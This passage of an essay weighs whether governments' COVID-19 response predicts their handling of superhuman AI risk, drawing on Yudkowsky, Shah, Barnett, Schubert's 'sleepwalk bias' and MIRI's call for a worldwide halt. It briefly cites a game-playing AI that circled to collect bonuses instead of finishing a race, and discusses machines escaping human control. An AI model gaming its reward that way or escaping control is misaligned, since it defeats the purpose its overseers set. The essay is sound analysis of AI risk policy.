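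| Binding law | The same forecast | The EU and some American states regulate the most capable models; the White House relies on a voluntary accord | Wrong about the EU if it counts as a government, right so far about Washington |
| Restraint | No deep cooperation between the United States and China before AI causes a disaster | Neither limits its own developers for the other's sake | Right so far |
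| Time available | AGI kills everyone before self-driving cars are a commercial product | Waymo sells driverless taxi rides in several American cities | Wrong, though he soon softened it |

The table omits his forecast that governments would do exactly the wrong thing in some unpredictable way, because nobody can score it. People can cite a reporting law that leaves out near misses as evidence for it or the British institute as evidence against it, depending on which view they favor.

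The verdict in the second row depends on how much credit governments get for preparing for pandemics before 2020. WHO members have had a legal duty to report dangerous outbreaks since 2007, and no similar worldwide duty exists for AI accidents. If governments get credit for that duty and for health agencies with thousands of staff, Yudkowsky may still be right about both countries. If those preparations count for almost nothing, as he seems to have thought, Britain has met the standard for effort.

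Neither country can yet show that its response to warnings about AI is effective. Having an institute full of experts proves little, since both countries topped the preparedness ranking and then did badly in 2020. It matters more whether a minister will act on the institute's findings when that means giving something up, and no minister has yet faced that choice.

Yudkowsky did not expect lockdowns, and later he did not expect presidents and prime ministers to discuss AI getting out of control. Both times he underestimated how much governments would do once they were frightened. The philosopher Stefan Schubert has called this kind of error "sleepwalk bias", the habit of predicting disasters as if nobody will react while they approach. After the British announcements of 2023, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that people who had found the danger obvious in 2021 saw governments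 doing nothing and concluded they were incapable of acting, when officials hadn't yet understood the evidence.

That explains the first row of the table well, but not the fourth. By late 2026, officials in Washington, Beijing and London had plainly heard the argument, and some had repeated it, but they still had not restrained AI development. Yudkowsky has done better on this forecast than anyone who expected understanding to lead quickly to action, and if he is right about AGI, it is the forecast that matters most for survival. Ngo did not predict quick action. His optimism depended on years of upheaval and several warning shots, and the world has had only a little of either.

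### The pessimists turn to governments

While arguing with Ngo in 2021, Yudkowsky said he would love to have a better theory, ten billion dollars, a drug that raises IQ by 20 points, and a government that believed everything he honestly told it about AGI. Eighteen months later, he started trying to get a government to believe him.

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. *TIME* then published Yudkowsky's reply, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would cap the computing power anyone could use, lower the cap as algorithms improved, and track every advanced chip sold. He argued that if a country outside the agreement built a forbidden data centre, the others should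 be willing to bomb it, even at some risk of nuclear war.

MIRI, where he worked, also changed course. For most of its existence it had done technical alignment research. In a strategy published in January 2024, it put policy and public communication first because it now thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. It now aimed for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI that is smarter than people.

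In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares made the same case to the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suggested a legal limit as low as eight of the best AI chips of 2024, with international monitoring of anyone who had more.

Although it looks like a reversal, most of this is consistent with what these people had said before, that governments would react with extreme incompetence. In 2021 Yudkowsky said that a few major governments could not stop AGI unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it. In his *TIME* article, he asked them to accept that risk. His estimate of what a halt would take had hardly changed, and he wrote that if governments agreed to one, he and his partner would tell each other that a miracle had happened.

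The main change was that MIRI had become more pessimistic about alignment research. This made a treaty look better by comparison, though still unlikely to succeed. Someone who gives a treaty a 2 percent chance of success should still work on it if alignment research has a 1 percent chance.

Yudkowsky also came to think that a halt might take somewhat less cooperation than he had assumed. In September 2021 he wrote that buying significant time would take an effort on the scale of the Second World War, and that governments would never come close. He later revised this because of an argument by Carl Shulman, whose case for hope Muehlhauser had laid out in 2013. Advanced chips come from a single supply chain that runs through one Dutch maker of lithography machines, ASML, so controlling it might take only as much cooperation as the First World War. This revision depends on the chip supply chain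 and does not assume that governments are any more competent than he had thought.

Yudkowsky and Soares do seem to have become more hopeful that people will listen to warnings about AI. In the *TIME* article, Yudkowsky described outsiders who, on first hearing about the risk of extinction, said that maybe nobody should build AGI. He called this saner than anything he had heard from the industry in twenty years. Soares wrote in 2025 that officials had responded better to blunt warnings than cautious colleagues had led him to expect. The book also finds hope in the avoidance of nuclear war, which many sensible people in the 1950s had thought inevitable. In 2021 Yudkowsky had called the hotline "lost social technology from a lost golden age". But willingness to listen doesn't make governments competent, and neither of them has withdrawn the judgement that governments handled COVID-19 terribly.

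A low opinion of governments gives some support to demanding a measure as crude as a ban on large training runs. A regulator that must decide which models are safe enough needs skill, good tests and independence from the companies it regulates. A ban requires less judgement, although enforcing it across borders would be extremely hard. In 2020, governments were much better at closing everything than at adjusting restrictions precisely, as Vallance later admitted about Britain.

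Yudkowsky himself said in 2021 that warning the public about AGI was risky, because officials might use the fear to justify building their own first. Two years later he warned readers of *TIME* that everyone on Earth would die. The American task force of October 2026 has "Super Intelligence" in its name, and the head of the intelligence services leads it. Its first stated purpose is to keep the American lead.

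## Objections to reasoning from the pandemic to AI

Yudkowsky got some of his forecasts about AI right, but that doesn't mean the pandemic was a good basis for them. He already distrusted governments in 2017 and might have made the same forecasts without the pandemic. By summer 2020, other researchers were objecting that a pandemic and AGI are too different for one to be much of a guide to the other. Later critics accused the pessimists of ignoring successes, or drew the opposite political lesson.

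### How much time governments would have

Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter summarizing alignment research, agreed that governments had handled the virus worse than they could have. But he pointed out that most acted within about two months, between mid-January and mid-March 2020. That was too slow for an epidemic, because cases that double every four days multiply about 30,000-fold in two months. Shah expected that in a slow takeoff, governments would have several years to make the decisions that matter. A two-month delay would take less than 6 percent of a three-year takeoff.

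Shah himself raised the objection that a virus pushes governments into a crisis mode in which they decide quickly, and that AI might never do that. Two months may therefore show how fast governments move when hospitals are filling up, which is very different from how fast they move when they have years. The Pandemic Agreement suggests that without an emergency they can take as much time as they have. In the four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, no government limited how capable a model may become.

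Matthew Barnett thought the pandemic was more like a fast AI takeoff than the slow one Krakovna had compared it with. In a fast takeoff, a very powerful system appears suddenly, much as the virus did, after a long period in which AI hardly mattered. In a slow one, AI would be doing a lot of the economy's work before anything went badly wrong, and its effects would be as obvious as those of cars. The virus's effects were less obvious. It took months of careful analysis to establish that it was worse than seasonal flu, and it mainly killed old people, whose deaths, Barnett suggested, society treats as less of a concern.

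Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, replied that pandemics were familiar even though this virus was new. Swine flu, bird flu and Ebola had all caused alarm within the previous two decades, and Bill Gates had been warning about the next outbreak. Lead time and warning shots are supposed to make a slow takeoff safer. The world had both, and most Western countries still failed to take basic precautions. Krakovna agreed with Pace but conceded that epidemics don't grow steadily more severe the way AI systems grow more capable, and she counted this difference as a reason for optimism about AI.

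Barnett correctly predicted that people would notice AI's dangers early. But Pace argued that people can notice a danger for years without doing much about it.

A slow takeoff could also require more from institutions than a fast one. One commenter argued that if several developers are close together, a safe system will have little lead over the dangerous ones, and may lose even that because of the extra work of making it safe. Somebody would then have to find the dangerous systems and shut them down.

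### Preventing a problem or limiting its damage

Alignment researchers hope to learn from the failures of weaker systems and avoid ever deploying a dangerous one. Shah said he too would be pessimistic about a plan to wait for a powerful system to fail and then mobilize governments. Pandemic policy in 2020 was mostly that kind of plan. He thought a fair comparison would look at what governments could have done before anyone knew about the virus, given what people knew then, and he wasn't sure they had done badly by that standard.

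Krakovna answered that people can help prevent pandemics by having less contact with wild animals that carry viruses and by making laboratories safer. Shah agreed that these measures lower the risk but said nobody could eliminate it. Shah's standard is fair, but governments don't look much better when judged by it. Exercises in Britain and the United States had exposed serious gaps before 2020, and masks are cheap enough to be worth stockpiling even if a pandemic is unlikely.

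Shah had also argued that the pandemic brought many new problems, whereas the causes of misalignment would be familiar by the time AI became really dangerous. For example, a country short of masks would normally buy them from somewhere the epidemic hadn't reached, but in 2020 there was no such place. A LessWrong moderator who writes as Raemon found this surprising and listed failures that had nothing to do with novelty:

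- The FDA obstructed testing.
- Hospitals didn't start reusing protective equipment, although they were clearly going to run short.
- Governments waited three weeks before locking down.
- The media played down the risk.
- The CDC and the WHO made misleading statements.

Shah accepted this and edited his comment to say that novelty didn't explain away the failures. But he doubted Raemon's suggestion that the FDA had used the one tool it had in order to justify its existence. He distrusted any explanation in which a small group working full time on something behaves very irrationally by its own standards. The later reviews partly support him, since the FDA had believed that dozens of public laboratories could already test for the virus.

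Another reader thought that if people can solve problems only after encountering them, AI will end in disaster. Shah replied that this depends on how broadly one describes the problem. For example, an AI trained on a boat-racing game learned to go round in circles collecting bonuses instead of finishing the race. One could describe this narrowly, as a quirk of one level of one game, or very broadly, as an AI system not doing people any good. A general solution to the very broad problem would solve alignment.

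The same ambiguity affects Krakovna's example of SARS. Her worry is that institutions will learn the narrow lesson when they need the broad one.

### Sleepwalk bias

Shah's last objection was that humanity had reduced deaths from COVID-19 to a fraction of what they could have been. Someone who simply projects the pandemic onto AI should therefore expect some pretty bad effects but not the worst one, extinction. Shah didn't believe this argument, but offered it as an answer to people who list civilization's failures and predict another. It is a good answer to them, but it gives little reassurance about AGI, because stopping half the attempts to build an uncontrollable AGI may save nobody, whereas a government that prevents half the deaths in a pandemic saves many people.

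The essay *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* (2020; "X-risks" are existential risks) argued that believers in civilizational inadequacy had correctly foreseen a slow and incoherent response, but had underestimated how strongly people would react once the danger was close. On 1 March, Wei Dai had predicted that 190 to 760 million people would eventually die. The lower figure is about ten times the estimated excess deaths by the end of 2021. Behavioural scientists advising the British government had been nearly certain that the public wouldn't obey a strict lockdown well enough, but compliance was higher than expected.

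The essay describes this reaction as part of a control system. People stayed at home when cases rose and went out again when cases fell. In places without much of a plan, each infected person therefore infected about one other, down from three or four at the start. Planning could lower that number further, and European lockdowns brought it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

But a reaction of fixed strength works only against a danger of limited size. A reaction that cuts new infections per case from 3.5 to 1 would cut them from 2 to about 0.6, which would end the epidemic. It would cut them from 8 only to about 2.3, and the virus would keep spreading fast. The essay accepts that the reaction would be too weak for some disasters, and adds that misaligned AGI might provoke a weaker one because people find that threat harder to comprehend.

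Stefan Schubert commented that he had used the term "sleepwalk bias" for underestimating such reactions, and the essay's author replied that the two ideas seemed to be mirror images. *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (Schubert 2016) had given two main causes of the bias. It's easier to extend a trend than to work out how people will respond to it, and forecasters confuse predicting a disaster with warning of one. A warning that prevents a disaster also looks wrong afterwards, so a record of failed predictions of disaster is hard to interpret.

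Readers answered with disasters that people did walk into, such as the First World War and the financial crisis of 2008. One suggested collecting a representative sample of past warnings to see how they turned out, while admitting that this would be hard. Schubert hadn't claimed that sleepwalking never happens, and he later added five conditions that make it more likely:

1. The disaster arrives too fast.
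2. It is unclear whether it will happen, or hard to observe.
3. Voters have more pressing concerns.
4. There are conflicts, or each party hopes that others will bear the cost.
5. The problem is technically harder than people first thought.

He named AGI as a possible example of the second. Yudkowsky thinks AGI meets all five. This may be why the charge of sleepwalk bias fits his forecasts about talk much better than his forecast about restraint.

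After the first wave of AI policy, Barnett (2023) criticized "the assumption of an inattentive humanity" in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*. Schubert had already objected to a story by the alignment researcher Marius Hobbhahn in which someone uses AI to make a virus that kills about a thousand people, and the public forgets it as quickly as an oil spill. Schubert argued that people understand oil spills, whereas this harm would come from a poorly understood technology that was getting more powerful every year. Barnett thought events had proved Schubert right, and his first example was Biden's executive order on AI.

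Trump revoked that order less than fifteen months later. Barnett also gave a 60 to 90 percent chance that the United States would adopt rules before 2035 with sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models. He may still be right, but his argument depends on attention lasting, and it can fade again.

The 2020 essay outlined a less steady scenario for AI, in which people raising the alarm would be mostly ignored through several small disasters. Attitudes would then change suddenly for no obvious reason, and governments would impose bans just before the crisis, or just too late. In September 2026, after Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that developers must slow down, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) observed in *AIpocalypse Now* that nearly everyone had agreed "almost overnight". He thought this was a bad sign because he believes decisions stop being rational once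 everybody is talking about an issue. The change of attitude fits the 2020 scenario well, but governments had not imposed any bans by early December.

Late bans may not achieve much. A commenter on the essay pointed out that by then developers might need only ten or a hundred times more computing power to reach superhuman AI, and better algorithms could soon make up the difference.

### Differences that make AI harder

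Some differences between the pandemic and AI favour the pessimists. AI companies expect enormous profits and can lobby to protect them, whereas nobody owned the virus or expected to get rich by making it more capable. Unlike the virus, AI also has many military uses, and Raemon thought there was a decent chance that the military or some other part of government would try to take over a leading project. People also have an instinctive fear of contagion and some memory of past plagues, but neither helps them imagine a machine that escapes control.

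The philosopher William MacAskill argued that even a selfish American government should be willing to pay trillions of dollars to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. At $10 million per life, a common figure in American policy, saving one percent of 300 million lives is worth $30 trillion. He saw this as a reason for hope, because something would have to go wildly wrong for governments to ignore such a risk. But vaccine capacity was also worth trillions of dollars to the world, and governments still bought too little of it.

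The more AI differs from a pandemic, the less anyone can learn about AI from one, whether the differences make coordination easier or harder. This is awkward for pessimists who cite profits and military rivalry. Both are good reasons to expect trouble with AI, but they would be equally good reasons if COVID-19 had never happened. They strengthen the inference from the pandemic only if pessimists argue that governments that fail at an easier task will fail at a harder one.

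### How much a list of failures proves

Ngo complained that Yudkowsky picked the pessimistic interpretations of the pandemic. To see roughly how much difference that makes, suppose again, with invented numbers, that an incompetent government fails at a given task 60 percent of the time and a competent one 30 percent, a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1. After one failure, someone who started at even odds, as Christiano did, would put the chance of competence at 33 percent.

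Raemon's list has five items. If each counts as independent evidence, the ratios multiply to 32 to 1 and the chance of competence falls to 3 percent.

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if, for a government of known competence, one failure doesn't make the next more likely. Failures that occur together only because the government is incompetent meet this condition, since the 60 percent figure already accounts for incompetence. But multiplying overstates the evidence when failures share a cause that could also affect a competent government. In the United States, faulty test kits hid the spread of the virus, which made it easier for agencies to reassure people, for journalists to repeat the reassurance and for governors to postpone lockdowns. Given the faulty kits, these later failures are to be expected from either sort of government, so they aren't further evidence of incompetence. If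 all five failures came from one such cause, the ratio is still only 2 to 1.

A success moves the estimate the other way, with a ratio of 7 to 4 in favour of competence (70 percent against 40).

| Illustrative evidence | Odds for competence | Chance of competence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| One failure | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| One failure and one success | 7 to 8 | 47% |
| Five independent failures | 1 to 32 | 3% |
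| Five failures from one shared cause | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| Five failures from two separate causes | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| The same, with one success | 7 to 16 | 30% |

Some successes should count for more. If a competent government has a 25 percent chance of getting a new vaccine to the public within a year and an incompetent one has a 5 percent chance, then a success multiplies by five the odds that the government is competent. Someone who had put the probability of competence at 33 percent would raise it to 71 percent.

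Selecting the evidence weakens the inference even more than shared causes do. Suppose a government makes twenty important, independent decisions, and a critic lists five that went wrong. An incompetent government would almost certainly have at least five failures, but a competent one would also have a 76 percent chance of at least five. Learning that the list exists should therefore lower the probability that the government is competent only from 50 to 43 percent. Reading the outcomes of all twenty decisions would be far more useful, although nine failures and eleven successes would leave the odds almost unchanged.

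Nobody in these discussions tried to make such a count, and it would be hard, because someone would have to decide what counts as a single decision and what would have counted as a success. Optimists who cite only the vaccines make the same mistake, as do rationalists who remember only their own foresight. *Did LessWrong call covid 19 early* points out that shops in several North American cities, including New York, had sold out of masks in January 2020, well before the oldest post about the virus it could find on the forum.

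### The lesson that governments overreach

Barnett worried more that governments would regulate AI hastily and badly than that they would ignore it. He cited a 1998 American law that made it illegal to break the copy protection on digital works, even for someone whose copying was otherwise legal. Critics say it discouraged useful research in cryptography while doing little to stop piracy.

Some opponents of lockdowns go much further. In *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic*, an essay for the Brownstone Institute, Roger Bate argues that governments answered uncertainty about the virus with extreme measures, treated dissent as a moral failing and rarely admitted mistakes. He expects the same with AI, where governments could use fear of terrorists or rogue states to justify permanent control over computing and research. Private companies, he argues, at least face lawsuits, competitors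 and damage to their reputations when they cause harm. Bate doesn't deny that AI is dangerous, but he argues that restraining it means relying on institutions that he thinks have shown they can't be trusted with such power.

Governments gave up more of their emergency powers than this suggests. Most European countries lifted their first stay-at-home orders within months, and many American states later limited what health officials may do. Lawsuits also can't discipline a company over a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. Bate also leaves out February 2020, when governments did too little, leaving many with few alternatives to severe restrictions later.

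Bate and Yudkowsky agree that institutions performed terribly, yet Bate fears a powerful regulator and Yudkowsky asks for a worldwide ban. Their disagreement is about AI, so the pandemic can't settle it. Someone who gives AGI a 90 percent chance of ruining humanity, as Soares did, should prefer clumsy restraint to none, but anyone who thinks the danger is small should fear the regulator more.

*Apocalypse Next*, from the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, also calls COVID-19 a warning shot, but recommends decentralized decisions and entrepreneurship over political control. That would have been good advice about testing in the United States, but it is much riskier for AGI if a single reckless developer can endanger everyone.

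### Academic comparisons

Academics have mostly used the pandemic to look for lessons about catastrophic risks in general, and have made fewer forecasts from it than the forum writers did. In its *COVID-19 project update* (2020), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge called the pandemic a vital case study of how humanity responds to global risks, while stressing that the virus itself did not threaten human extinction or the collapse of civilization. A later research agenda proposed looking for "inflection points", the decisions or failures to decide that significantly changed the course of the pandemic. This method accounts for shared causes better than a list of failures does, because it involves identifying which decisions led to the others.

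In *Apocalypse Now*, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2020) used the pandemic to refine their earlier model, in which a disaster depends on the hazard and on how exposed and vulnerable a society is. They used it to examine why international law and institutions had fallen short, and how fragile these might be in the face of a threat to humanity's whole future. On this approach, weak institutions are part of the danger, so it makes little sense to estimate the risk from AI first and consider governments afterwards.

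Researchers can also ask officials directly how they think about such dangers. In *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed people involved in governing new technologies, including civil servants working for the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Union. Scepticism was one of the main themes they found. Interviews can't show what these officials would do in a crisis, but they concern the relevant kind of risk, which a study of pandemic policy may not.

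How well a country did in the pandemic has not determined what its writers learned from it. In New Zealand, which had fewer deaths than expected in 2020 and 2021, *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks* (2021) took the pandemic as a warning that large-scale harm can come unexpectedly soon, and noted how slowly the country had begun to plan for long-term risks. In the United States, which did much worse, Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Not Just (Computer) Viruses* presents the government's experience of pandemic preparedness as a model for detecting threats from AI. It credits the authorities with refining ways to identify biological threats quickly, although in February 2020 they also had a plan for doing this and the test kits didn't work.

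The most direct comparison is in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), from Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs. *Breaking the deadlock* uses case studies to examine how a crisis could lead countries to cooperate on AI. The Chernobyl disaster led to international norms on nuclear safety, the financial crisis of 2007–08 to new rules for banks, and the WannaCry computer attacks of 2017 to stronger national cybersecurity agencies. COVID-19 is the cautionary example. The case studies suggest that governments make the best use of a crisis when the institutions, experts and monitoring systems they need already exist. After Chernobyl, for instance, they could negotiate through the International Atomic Energy Agency.

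That matches South Korea's experience with testing, and it gives governments something to do before a warning shot. Chatham House also notes that British policymakers freed up resources by treating COVID-19 as a security threat. Treating AI the same way could encourage governments to race to build AGI, as Yudkowsky feared.

Case studies like these can show how a crisis sometimes leads to reform, but not how often. Governments reformed something after three of the four crises, but a researcher could have chosen other crises after which they did nothing. A reliable estimate would need a broad sample of disasters and near misses, chosen without regard to what happened next. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI, lists a historical review of responses to emergencies and catastrophes as work that still needs to be done.
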